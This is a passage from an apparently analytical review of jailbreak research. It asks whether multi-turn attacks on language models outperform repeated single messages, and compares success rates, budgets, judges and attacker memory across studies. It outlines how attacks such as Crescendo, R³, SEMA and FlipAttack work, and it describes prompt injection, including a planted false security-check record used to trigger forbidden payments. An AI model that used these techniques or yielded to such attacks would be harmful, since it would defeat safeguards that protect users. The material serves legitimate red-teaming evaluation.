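In *Not All Turns Matter*, also from May 2026, He and colleagues tested single-turn and multi-turn attackers together. They gave conversations up to five turns and adjusted the settings of the single-turn attacks so that those attacks would make roughly as many target calls. PAIR, for instance, got five. Both PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies from earlier replies, belong on the adaptive single-message step of the ladder. Jailbreak-R1 writes messages without reading replies, so it belongs on one of the first two steps, depending on how many messages it sends, which the paper doesn't report.

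The attacker models were not the same. The table shows success rates on the 159 HarmBench requests, according to HarmBench's own judge.

| Attack | Format | Attacker model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single messages | Qwen2.5 7B | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single messages | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Single messages | Its own trained model | 45.9% | 34.0% | 2.5% |
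| Crescendo | Conversation | GPT-4o | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorAttack | Conversation | GPT-4o | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| MUSE-A | Conversation | GPT-4o | 51.6% | 18.2% | 6.9% |
| Untrained attacker | Conversation | Qwen2.5 3B | 44.9% | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| He and colleagues' trained attacker | Conversation | Qwen2.5 3B | 87.8% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

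On the Qwen and Llama targets, none of the untrained multi-turn attacks beat AutoDAN-Turbo, even though four of them used GPT-4o, a much stronger attacker model. AutoDAN-Turbo led the best of them by 7 points on Qwen and 8 on Llama, within the margin of error of about ±11. Using multiple turns therefore gave these attacks no visible advantage on either target.

The result reverses on gpt-oss-20b, where ActorAttack (another name for ActorBreaker) succeeded on 40.9% of requests and none of the three single-turn attacks reached 4%. The margin on the difference is about ±8 points. A stronger attacker model can't fully explain this gap, because the untrained 3B model, smaller than the one PAIR used, still reached 22.6% in five-turn conversations. On Llama, though, the same model did 12 points worse than PAIR. PAIR and the multi-turn attack also give their attacker models different instructions,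 so part of the gap on either target may come from how the messages are written.

Even on gpt-oss-20b, where conversations clearly beat these three single-turn attacks, the result depends on which single-turn attacks one picks. In the *Fair ASR* tests, the single-message attack ReNeLLM averaged a 98.7% success rate over five targets, including both sizes of gpt-oss, so conversations are not the only way to break gpt-oss-20b.

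The judge affects the comparison too. He and colleagues averaged each attack's success rate over the three targets and three sets of requests, and repeated the scoring with two other judges.

| Judge | Best single-turn attack | Best untrained multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | AutoDAN-Turbo, 40.9% | X-Teaming, 38.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | AutoDAN-Turbo, 43.9% | X-Teaming, 43.9% |
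| GPT-4o | Jailbreak-R1, 36.3% | ActorAttack, 41.2% |

Single-turn attacks win, tie or lose by a few points against multi-turn attacks, depending on the judge. Averaging across targets hides a split between them that is much larger than any of these differences.

The trained attacker averaged 85.0% success when He and colleagues trained it on the same model it then attacked. That was 44 points above the best single-turn attack, and the average stayed above 80% with both other judges. The gap is much larger than the uncertainty about the requests. The paper's confidence intervals compare only two trained multi-turn attackers, but on HarmBench they extend no more than about six points either way.

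The 44-point gap combines the effect of conversation with the effect of practising on the target, and it is unclear how much each contributes. The settings He and colleagues report imply 4,160 practice conversations, or about 13,000 replies from the target at roughly three per conversation, and the test budget excludes all of them. No single-turn attacker was given the same practice. Jailbreak-R1 had its own training, but He and colleagues used the published version without adapting it to their targets.

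The target ran at temperature 0 throughout, so repeating one fixed message would have been a weak baseline, and the test doesn't include it.

### Ten messages against ten turns

In *SEMA-Auto* (October 2026), Feng and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 1, which makes resampling a real alternative. Their main metric, ASR@1, scores only the final turn, which they argue makes a conversation comparable with a single message. Each side then has one scored reply, but the conversation can use more target calls. SEMA-Auto, an attacker trained to decide when to stop, averaged 3.7 turns on HarmBench. On GPT-4.1-mini, its ASR@1 was 90.6%, against 15.1% for Jailbreak-R1, which sent a single message per attempt.

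Counting success on any of the first ten replies makes the budgets more equal. By Feng and colleagues' own reasoning, this any-turn rate should be compared with a single-turn attack's ASR@10. If ASR@10 is not available, its upper limit can be calculated from ASR@1 as 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^10. The second row of the table applies this formula to Jailbreak-R1.

| HarmBench requests | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
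|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1, one message | 29.6% | 21.4% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, upper limit for ten messages | 97% | 91% | 81% | 68% | 63% |
| FlipAttack, one message | 0.0% | 1.3% | 44.0% | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| Crescendo, any turn | 54.7% | 56.6% | 44.0% | 49.1% | 35.2% |
| X-Teaming, any turn | 62.2% | 62.6% | 66.2% | 61.5% | 48.1% |
| GOAT, any turn | 67.9% | 66.7% | 68.6% | 64.2% | 47.8% |
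| SEMA, any turn | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 78.0% | 67.9% |
| SEMA-Auto, any turn | 96.9% | 88.1% | 96.9% | 87.4% | 74.8% |

SEMA-Auto's success rate exceeds the upper limit for ten Jailbreak-R1 messages on three of the five targets. On GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o, the lead holds after accounting for the uncertainty in both figures, so ten Jailbreak-R1 messages would not have matched SEMA-Auto on either model, whatever the mix of easy and hard requests. The lead on DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be due to that uncertainty. SEMA-Auto also made fewer than ten calls on most requests.

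In contrast, the untrained multi-turn attacks (Crescendo, X-Teaming and GOAT) stay below the upper limit on all five targets, although GOAT comes within four points of it on GPT-4o. Repeated single-turn attempts could therefore equal or beat all three attacks on every target, depending on how the difficulty of the requests varies.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the SABER study narrows the range. It found an 84% success rate for 20 independent Jailbreak-R1 messages on the same requests, with the same judge. Each further attempt adds no more, on average, than the one before, so an attack that rises from 15.1% after one attempt to 84% after 20 must have reached at least 48% after ten. The ten-message rate should therefore lie between 48% and 81%, allowing for small differences between the two studies. Crescendo, at 44.0%, falls just below that range. X-Teaming and GOAT fall inside it, so it is unclear whether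 they have an advantage. SEMA-Auto reaches 96.9% within ten turns, which is 13 points (about ±6) higher than even the 20-message rate.

FlipAttack, which applies a fixed transformation to the request, is a much stronger baseline on some targets. It almost never works on the two small open models, but on DeepSeek-V4-Flash a single FlipAttack message succeeded on 47.8% of requests, as many as GOAT broke in up to ten turns and more than Crescendo did. Ten such messages would break at least as many requests as one, and could in principle break nearly every request. So even SEMA-Auto's lead on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is unproven against repeated FlipAttack messages.

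The any-turn figures also need some caution. They cover only the turns an attack took, which favours long conversations. The older attacker SEMA always runs for seven turns, so it gets seven chances to succeed, while SEMA-Auto often stops after two or three. Two results for Jigsaw Puzzle, which splits a request into fragments, are also hard to reconcile. On GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 61.6% of requests when Feng and colleagues judged its last reply, but on only 28.9% when any of the first ten replies could count. That can happen only if many conversations ran past ten turns or if the two figures come from different runs.

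Newer models resisted single messages far more strongly. FlipAttack, the only single-turn attack in that part of the study, succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5.4, 0.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% on GPT-6 Astra. SEMA-Auto, after training against each of these models, reached 53.5%, 66.0% and 38.4% on the final reply of one conversation. Ten independent conversations, which can use up to 100 target calls, raised the rate to 91.8% on GPT-5.4 and 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Crescendo, which had no such training, reached 9.4%, 14.5% and 3.8% on the three models. The large gap is again between a multi-turn attacker trained against the target and a single-turn attack without that training.

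### The same attacker trained both ways

*David vs. Goliath* (February 2026) comes closest to removing that difference, because both of its attackers practised on the target. In its unusual setting, an attacker with no tools tries to persuade the target, an AI agent with tools such as email and banking, to take a prohibited action. Software checks whether the agent took the action, so judge error has almost no effect on the score.

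The single-turn attacker could write one message of up to 1,024 tokens, while the multi-turn attacker could send up to three messages of 64 tokens each. Their peak success rates, 73.1% and 77.4% respectively, therefore compare one call to the target model with a conversation of up to three calls. Both setups used the same base model, but the total length of the attacker's text differed.

The remaining gap of 4.3 points is small compared with its uncertainty. The test had 41 tasks, so the gap is fewer than two tasks. If each task tended to either always succeed or always fail, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±19 points in an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison would have a narrower margin if the same tasks were hard for both attackers, but the paper doesn't report one. Each figure is also the highest point on a fluctuating training curve, so both are slightly too high.

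Both attackers settled on one short, direct instruction. The single-message attacker used only about 70 of its 1,024 tokens, and the three-turn attacker did not develop a gradual build-up. Any benefit from the extra turns may therefore have come mainly from having more attempts.

With one message per attempt, the finished attacker succeeded on 67.0% of attempts, and its estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 80.4%. By the same reasoning as for Jailbreak-R1, a rough estimate is that three independent messages would succeed on between 70% and 80% of tasks. The conversation's 77.4% success rate falls inside that range, so repetition alone could account for its whole advantage in this setting.

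## Does an attacker gain by learning from the target's replies?

An attacker can use the target's replies to decide what to ask next. This is different from repeating the same question, and from the effect that the earlier conversation has on the target. If the bookshop's chatbot refuses a question about the murderer's motive and the customer asks about the alibis in a new chat, the refusal has shaped her next question, but the new chat doesn't include it.

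If an attacker asks a chatbot ten questions, each with an independent 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 40% of the time. If she learns enough from each failure to raise the next question's chance by one percentage point, this rises to 63%, even though the chatbot itself is unchanged.

Feedback can also mislead an attacker, because replies to the same message vary and a single refusal is weak evidence that the message doesn't work. If a message succeeds 30% of the time, an attacker who drops any message after one refusal has a 70% chance of dropping it, perhaps for a worse one.

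### R³ and the memory of failed turns

The R³ attack from Novikova and colleagues is the most direct reply to the resampling explanation. After each turn, a judge model scores the reply's risk from 0 to 100, labels the attack a success or failure, and writes a short explanation. If the score doesn't beat the best so far, R³ removes the exchange from the conversation. Another model keeps a summary of what the attacker tried, why it failed and what remains open, and the attacker uses that summary to write its next message. A run allows ten turns and ten retries, for a total of 20 target calls. Once the retries run out, R³ keeps every turn regardless of score.

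Novikova and colleagues compared R³ with Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack, limiting each method to 20 target calls per run. They tested six targets on 15 requests from the original Crescendo study and 90 from HarmBench. The table shows the HarmBench results, and each figure is for whichever of two attacker models did better. Five runs can use up to 100 target calls.

| Target | R³, one run | R³, five runs | Best rival, five runs |
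|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.4% | 41.1% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.9% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 27.8% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.6% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

The R³ paper gives three reasons for thinking that resampling doesn't explain its results. One is that R³ wins at equal budgets, and that a single run beats five runs of every rival on four of the six HarmBench targets. The paper's table shows the single run winning on only three targets (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B), and its results section names the same three. Those wins are uncertain, since they are 6 to 11 points and the margin of error is about ±11. On the Crescendo requests, one run of R³ never beats the best rival's five, though it ties on two targets. The lead at equal budgets is much more certain. On GPT-4o, five runs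 of R³ beat five runs of the best rival by 27 points, with a margin of error of about ±13.

However, the versions of the rival attacks tested were unusually weak, so they were easy to beat. In Novikova and colleagues' tests, one run of Crescendo succeeded on at most 7% of the HarmBench requests on GPT-4o, while Zhang and colleagues measured 67% with ten interactions and three judges. These figures don't conflict, because the requests and judges differed and Novikova and colleagues used two Mistral models from early 2024 as attackers.

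The R³ study also leaves the main question open, because it doesn't compare R³ with repeated single messages. The Best-of-N results of Hughes and colleagues give a rough idea of how resampling might do. With 100 randomly altered messages per request, they broke 50% of HarmBench requests on GPT-4o and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R³ reached 42% and 28%, respectively, with up to 100 calls. This doesn't prove that resampling is better, because R³ stops early when it succeeds and the two studies differed in requests, judges and temperature. But R³'s success rates are not evidence of an advantage over resampling.

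Novikova and colleagues then accept part of the resampling explanation. About half of R³'s turns fail and lead to deletion, only 15% to 21% of these deletions lead straight to a turn that R³ keeps, and most conversations of more than one turn use up all ten retries. They describe the attack as limited rejection sampling with memory, and they see its heavy use of retries as an accurate account of how it works, not a weakness. The remaining question is whether memory makes the retries more effective.

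### What memory adds

An experiment by Novikova and colleagues addresses whether an attacker gains by learning from the target's replies. They ran four versions of R³, each with the same limit on calls to the target.

| Version | Target sees failed turns | What the attacker remembers of them | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | No | A summary | 51.1% |
| Explicit feedback | No | The judge's explanations | 48.3% |
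| Forgetful | No | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No deletion | Yes | A summary | 35.6% |

Remembering failed turns adds 12 points when the attacker gets the judge's explanations and 15 when it gets the summary. (The paper's discussion puts the effect of memory at 20 points, but its table shows 15.) If only the number of tries mattered, all four versions should do about equally well. Memory isn't enough by itself, since the attack does just as badly when the attacker remembers its failures but the target can still see them.

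The forgetful attacker still reads the replies to turns that R³ keeps, so the 12 to 15 points measure only the gain from learning from failures. The full gain from feedback could be higher. Novikova and colleagues also didn't test an attacker that forgets its failures while the target still sees them, so the experiment can't show how much memory helps in an ordinary conversation, where refusals stay in the target's context.

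The size of the effect is also uncertain. The experiment used GPT-4o for the 90 HarmBench requests and Llama 3 8B for the 15 Crescendo requests, and the reported averages appear to give both sets equal weight. One Crescendo request therefore shifts an average by more than three points. If the versions are treated as unrelated samples, the margin of error on a 15-point difference is about ±19 points. A paired analysis might give a much smaller margin because all versions used the same requests, but the paper doesn't include that analysis.

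A further problem is that the same judge model explains failures to the attacker, ends the run and awards the final score. The attacker may learn from those explanations what this judge counts as a success, as well as what the target will allow. In one example, the judge declared a success while giving the reply a risk score of only 35 out of 100. The targets are also old, and Novikova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the most recent models.

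The judge's scores were a less useful guide than its explanations. On HarmBench, conversations that scored above 20 were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but higher scores added little. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. R³ keeps a turn only if it beats the best score so far, which is almost impossible after a very high score. It then uses its remaining retries on turns that it rejects, some of which might have been useful. An attack that follows feedback too rigidly can therefore waste target calls.

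### An attacker that reads no replies

If an attacker needed the target's replies, one that planned every message in advance should do badly. In *SEMA*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to write all its messages, up to seven, before the target had answered any of them. The table gives average success rates on Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with one conversation per request, scored on its final turn.

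| Attack | Replies used to write the messages | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | None | 80.1% | 75.0% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | None | 39.4% | 37.5% |
| Crescendo | GPT-4.1-mini's | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4o's | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| FITD | GPT-4.1-mini's | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| GOAT | GPT-4.1-mini's | 22.6% | 18.9% |

SEMA succeeded about twice as often as the best attack that used replies, but the comparison was unfair to those attacks. Feng and colleagues let each of them talk to the model named in the table, then sent the attack's messages unchanged to every target. An attack that had adapted to GPT-4.1-mini's replies could not adapt to Llama's. Even when GPT-4.1-mini was the target, it generated new replies, which the copied messages might not fit. Feng and colleagues also switched off an optional part of another attack, ActorAttack, that revises messages during the conversation.

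In their SEMA-Auto study, Feng and colleagues ran the interactive attacks live. X-Teaming's average on the same three targets rose to 52.8% on AdvBench and 56.8% on HarmBench. Some of that gain may come from a judge that can stop the attack at a successful reply, which matters when only the final turn is scored. Crescendo gained about six points on HarmBench but lost six on AdvBench. SEMA beat both by at least 20 points, at 80.0% and 77.0%, so an attacker can do very well without reading the target's replies during the attack.

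SEMA had, however, learned from replies during training, when it wrote conversations for Llama 3.1 8B and received a reward based on the last reply. The published settings imply about 35,000 training conversations. SEMA also trained on 80% of the requests in AdvBench, though it did nearly as well on HarmBench, which it had not trained on. It was just as successful against GPT-4.1-mini as against Llama. What it learned from Llama's replies evidently worked on another model, which made live feedback less necessary.

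Learning from replies may still help against models the attacker didn't train on. SEMA-Auto, which uses the target's replies, averaged 82.6% success on AdvBench across five targets, compared with 74.5% for SEMA, although SEMA scored 1.5 points higher on the model both had trained against. Their training also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gain.

The SEMA study also compares conversations with resampling when neither attacker reads the target's replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, one SEMA conversation of up to seven turns succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench requests, while ten independent messages from Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 70.5%. The nine-point lead is about as large as the margin of error, but the conversation used fewer calls and only its last reply counted. Five SEMA conversations, using at most 35 calls, succeeded on 96.8% of requests, compared with 93.5% for 50 Jailbreak-R1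 messages.

The result reverses on Llama 3.1 8B, where one SEMA conversation succeeded on 70.6% of requests and five messages from ADV-LLM succeeded on 92.6%. ADV-LLM had an advantage here because its developers had trained it on HarmBench requests with full access to the closely related Llama 3 8B.

Jailbreak-R1 does not read the target's replies, yet ten of its messages did at least as well against GPT-4.1-mini as ten turns of Crescendo, X-Teaming or GOAT, which all read replies. Those three reached between 44% and 69% when success at any turn counted.

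### Feedback switched on and off

Many reported gains from adaptation combine the effects of feedback and extra attempts, as in Reddy and colleagues' AutoAdv results. Another example is *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, while attackers who could revise them succeeded on 31% to 95%, depending on the agent. But these attackers had up to 64 attempts, compared with one for the original injections.

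It is also hard to tell from the timing of successes whether the attacker gains from reading replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of TAP's 477 successes on Fable 5 came at the first step, before the attacker had read any replies, and concludes that further refinement brings diminishing returns. But pure resampling would produce the same pattern, because the easy requests would succeed early and leave the harder ones. Feedback could therefore be improving the attacker's messages even as its success rate per step declines.

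A better test compares the adaptive attack with independent repeats of its own first step. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper mainly about monitoring models for misuse, ran this comparison on 100 requests, with 20 runs of each. The attacker had up to ten tries and learned after each one whether it had worked. Repeating the first try independently would have succeeded more often at every limit from two tries to ten. The researchers then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised first-try success from 20% to 26%, but independent repeats still did better. Adaptation did better only when the attacker could also see successful and failed attempts from other runs, and the margin was negligible.

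The result is slightly stronger than it looks, because the researchers estimated the success of repetition by putting each request's observed first-try rate into the basic formula, which on average underestimates it. They do not establish why adaptation did worse. One possibility is that an attacker that sees its earlier failures keeps producing variations on them, while independent tries are more varied.

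*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that can test drafts on the target and revise them before submitting a final attack. At the same number of target calls, this worked better than independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the budget. In *Fair ASR*, by contrast, TAP's lead over random changes disappeared as the budget grew. The GPT-Red attacker also has a terminal and chooses what to test, so it may be better at turning replies into useful experiments. Whether feedback helps probably depends on how well the attacker can use it.

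Choosing the next tactic adaptively may matter less than having several tactics. *MAJIC* (2025) describes an attack that switches between ways of disguising a request and learns which switches work. Versions that used the disguises in a fixed order or picked them at random still beat most rival attacks, with fewer queries. The full version's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 12% with one query to 96% with 40. That rise is not evidence of learning, because 40 independent tries at 12% each could in principle reach over 99%.

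*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) found a larger role for memory. The attacker's success rate fell by 26 points when it could not use its record of earlier attacks, and by 57 when it chose attacks at random. Because that record covers other requests, the 26-point drop reflects the value of experience gained across a campaign, not of what an attacker learns from one target's refusals to one request. The budget was also not fixed, though the version without memory used more and still did worse.

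Two studies of attacks on AI agents held the number of attempts fixed. *SIR* (2026) gave its attacker ten rounds against agents that operate a computer, with or without lessons from failed attempts, and reported that the lessons helped. *CoER* (2026), which gives a more detailed breakdown for prompt injection, allowed a trained attacker at most three injections per task against Qwen3.5-9B, over 1,187 tasks.

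| What the attacker could see | ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 38.75% | – |
| History without the target's latest behaviour | 36.8% | −1.94 points |
| History from other tasks | 36.0% | −2.78 points |
| History without its own earlier attempts | 35.8% | −2.95 points |
| No history at all | 29.57% | −9.18 points |

The attacker scored nine points lower with all history removed, well beyond the margin of about ±4, so it did better with feedback than with three attempts made without memory. The smaller losses all fall within that margin. Replacing the history with one from other tasks preserved most of the benefit, so much of that benefit can't have come from learning how the target had responded to the current task. The attacker may have learned general lessons about the target, or it may have performed worse without history because it lacked the kind of input it had seen in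 training. Parts of the history may also overlap, in which case removing one would make little difference even if the attacker was using it.

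## Does earlier conversation make the target easier to jailbreak?

Earlier turns could help even an attacker who ignores every reply, by changing how the target treats the next message. Resampling single messages can't reproduce this effect of target context, so clear evidence for it would count heavily against the resampling explanation. Researchers test for it by keeping the attacker's words as constant as they can and changing what the target sees beforehand.

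### The same text in one message or several

Gibbs and colleagues sent the same disguised requests to 2024 models both whole and in pieces. The whole requests succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%. With 382 tests, the margin of error on this three-point difference is about ±6 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

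They put more weight on requests that worked in only one format, which made up half of all successes on Claude 3 Opus. But they ran each prompt only once, so chance could easily produce such a share. For example, it would if the attack worked two-thirds of the time on some requests, whichever format was used, and never on the rest.

The direction of the disagreement is more informative. If the two formats are equally effective, about as many requests should succeed only when divided as only when whole. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful requests worked only when divided and 8.3% only when whole. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are five and one out of 12 successful requests. If those were the real counts, equally effective formats would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. On GPT-3.5 the imbalance was reversed, with a third of successful requests working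 only when whole and none only when divided. Gibbs and colleagues doubt that chance explains all of this, since several models show a clear imbalance, but small samples also produce imbalances in both directions.

Poor comprehension may explain part of the GPT-3.5 result. That model understood only 16.7% of the divided attacks and 25.0% of the whole ones, and six of the eight models understood the divided version less often. Among attacks that the target understood, the success rate was 28.7% for whole messages and 36.1% for divided ones. Splitting a request may therefore make a model less likely to understand it but more likely to comply when it does. The evidence is weak because models did not understand the same set of attacks in both formats.

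In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) turned 537 successful conversations by the human testers in Li, Han and colleagues' study into single messages. They merged all of the attacker's messages in each conversation and left out the target's replies. They did this in three fixed layouts and sent each version to four targets.

| Target | Conversation | Merged message, each of three layouts | Best of the three layouts |
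|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2%, 81.4%, 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2%, 62.6%, 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8%, 87.5%, 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2%, 87.3%, 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues' headline gain of 17.5 points, on GPT-4o, compares the most harmful of three replies with the last reply of one conversation, which they acknowledge is a best case. Averaged over the four targets, a merged message in a single layout did only about 2 points better than the conversation, while the best of three did 11 points better, so most of the gain comes from having three tries. Three runs of the original conversations on GPT-4o could have reached a success rate anywhere from 71.5% to 98%, depending on how much the requests varied in difficulty. The pattern was the same for Llama Guard 3, a model that filters harmful text. It let through 66.1%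 of the conversations and only 57% to 59% of the merged messages in any one layout, but at least one of the three layouts got through 71.0% of the time.

Two other differences favour the merged messages in this comparison. A merged message asks for all the answers at once, so the judge scores material that would have been in earlier, unscored replies of the conversation. The human testers had also written their messages in response to other targets, so a later message might not fit what GPT-4o had just replied. But the threshold for success was low, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only replies with the maximum score count, the merged messages did worse than the conversations in ten of the 12 combinations of target and layout. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate by this measure was 31.7% for the conversations and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the merged messages, perhaps because one reply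 had to cover several questions.

Removing the turn boundaries and the target's own replies made little difference on average, with gains on two targets and small losses on the other two. This is evidence against a large effect of turn structure, but the merged message contains everything the attacker wrote, so the target still receives the same build-up in one block. People had also found the wording through conversation, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could have written the merged message without one. Some tactics seemed to need real turns, including those that refer back to a refusal. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also reports evidence for an effect of turn structure, since the same content worked better as a simulated dialogue than as one merged message.

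Two studies compared how the target model represents the different formats internally. A language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. In one of the studies, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) gave three small open models the full conversation, the latest message alone or the whole conversation merged into one message. The separation was generally clearest with the full conversation, so turn structure changed how the models represented the text. But a clearer signal of harm should, if anything, help a model refuse. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding the harm from the model, but note that their evidence is correlational.

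They also summarise *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Crescendo on one Llama model. It found similar internal states for merged and multi-turn versions of the same attack. The two findings are compatible because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez measured the attacker's message. Neither comparison measures how much more often a target complies when the text comes in separate turns.

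### How much of the history an attack needs

Another approach is to remove the earlier turns and replay only the final messages in a new chat. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that still reaches the original score. Wei and colleagues measured it for successful attacks of up to five turns by X-Teaming and by TROJail, whose attacker model is trained against its target. They divided it by the length of the attack, so a ratio of 1 means the replay needed every message.

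For two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so these averages mean the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases. For longer attacks, the average was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger test, 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming averaged 0.51, from which Wei and colleagues concluded that about half of the sequence is sufficient.

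However, Wei and colleagues report no repeated replays, so luck may have affected these ratios. To see what chance alone could produce, suppose that the earlier messages make no difference and that every replay, whatever its length, has a 20% chance of reaching the original score. In a two-turn attack, the last message alone then works 20% of the time, for a ratio of 0.5. In another 16% of cases it fails and the two-message replay works, for a ratio of 1. The average over the attacks that have a horizon is

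(0.20 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1) / 0.36 = 0.72

The same calculation for longer attacks gives the last column of the table.

| Length of attack | Measured ratio | Ratio from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 0.73 and 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 3 turns | about 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 4 turns | about 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 5 turns | 0.51 (larger test) | 0.51 |

In this invented case, the last message works exactly as well as all five, yet the average ratio for five-turn attacks is about a half. The published ratios therefore don't establish whether an attack needs half of its history or only its last message. If each replay had a 20% chance of success, all five replays of a five-turn attack would fail about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues leave the horizon undefined when every replay fails, and they don't report how often this happened. If it was rare, at least some of the replays must have had a much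 better chance than 20%.

The horizon also depends on small differences in score. In the one attack that Wei and colleagues describe in detail, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5 and the last two together scored 5, so the horizon is two turns. If the judge sometimes gives the same reply a 4 and sometimes a 5, the horizon could change without any change in the target.

The two-turn attacks are the most useful for the resampling question. In more than half of those with a horizon, the target didn't have to see the first turn, so an attacker who had already found the last message could resample that message alone.

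### Continuing with less history

Wei and colleagues also tested whether earlier turns help an attack that has not yet succeeded. They ran the restart experiment described above with X-Teaming and ActorBreaker on 159 HarmBench requests and six targets. The table shows the average over the six targets for each of the three starting points, with up to five more turns from each.

| | Whole failed conversation | Best turn, full history | Best turn, shortened history |
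|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming: gain in ASR | 8.8 points | 10.5 points | 17.4 points |
| X-Teaming: target calls per request | 17.1 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| ActorBreaker: gain in ASR | 14.2 points | 14.2 points | 19.2 points |
| ActorBreaker: target calls per request | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.6 |

The shortened history gave the largest gain for both attacks on all six targets. The replays used to find the shortened history did not count towards the limit on extra turns, but the table includes them. For ActorBreaker, they raised the number of calls by 40%, so extra chances may explain part of the shortened history's five-point advantage over the full history. For X-Teaming, the shortened history needed slightly fewer calls on average because it succeeded sooner.

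Even the X-Teaming comparison does not quite match budgets. A run stops when it succeeds, so versions with the same average budget can have different maximums, and a request that never succeeded still got its replays on top of the five extra turns. The replays also gave the shortened version a better start, because it continued from a replay that had scored at least as high as the original turn, and perhaps sometimes higher, while the full-history version started from the original score. A fairer test would let both versions replay their history equally often.

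These results still make it unlikely that a long history was helping. If the accumulated turns had been making the targets easier to jailbreak, removing them should have lowered the success rate, and it didn't on any of the six targets. Going back to the best turn without shortening the history added only 1.7 points for X-Teaming and none for ActorBreaker. R³, by contrast, did much better when it deleted refusals from the target's context. Novikova and colleagues note that X-Teaming, GOAT and ActorAttack normally leave refusals in the context, so those attacks may have a disadvantage that a new single message would not.

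### A technique that needs earlier messages

The largest increase in jailbreak success from adding earlier messages comes from a test of AI agents that handle payments. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated bank's agent break its payment rules. Uchibeke replayed each attack on 14 models, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the full sequence. The agent's own records showed where the money went, so no judge was needed to score the outcome.

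The most relevant results come from the three settings in which the agent was allowed to pay some recipients but not others. For one class of attack, forbidden payments rose from 1 in 2,184 runs with the last message alone to 112 in 2,183 with the full sequence. For all other classes together, they rose from 9 in about 37,000 runs to 18 in about 35,000, which could be chance. Reporting only the overall rise, from 10 forbidden payments to 130, would suggest that conversation helps attacks in general, so Uchibeke recommends reporting such gains by technique.

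Repeating the last message would not have produced the jump, because at a success rate of 1 in 2,184, ten tries would succeed less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the full sequences. But the single-message replay removes the text of the earlier messages as well as the context they provided. Of the 112 successes, 111 came from 103 attempts in which the attacker had planted a false record of a completed security check. The last-message results for this group cover only 532 runs, which is exactly 38 attempts on each of 14 models. This suggests that in the other 65 attempts the false record was in an earlier message, so the target never saw it in the single-message replay.

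The attack may therefore depend on the content of the earlier messages, not on sending them as separate turns. One of those messages might have worked alone, or the whole sequence might have worked as a single message, which is how Ha and colleagues merged theirs, but Uchibeke tested neither. The evidence is also limited, despite the thousands of runs, because the 103 attempts came from eight contest sessions, only seven of the 14 models made any of the forbidden payments, and each model received each version once.

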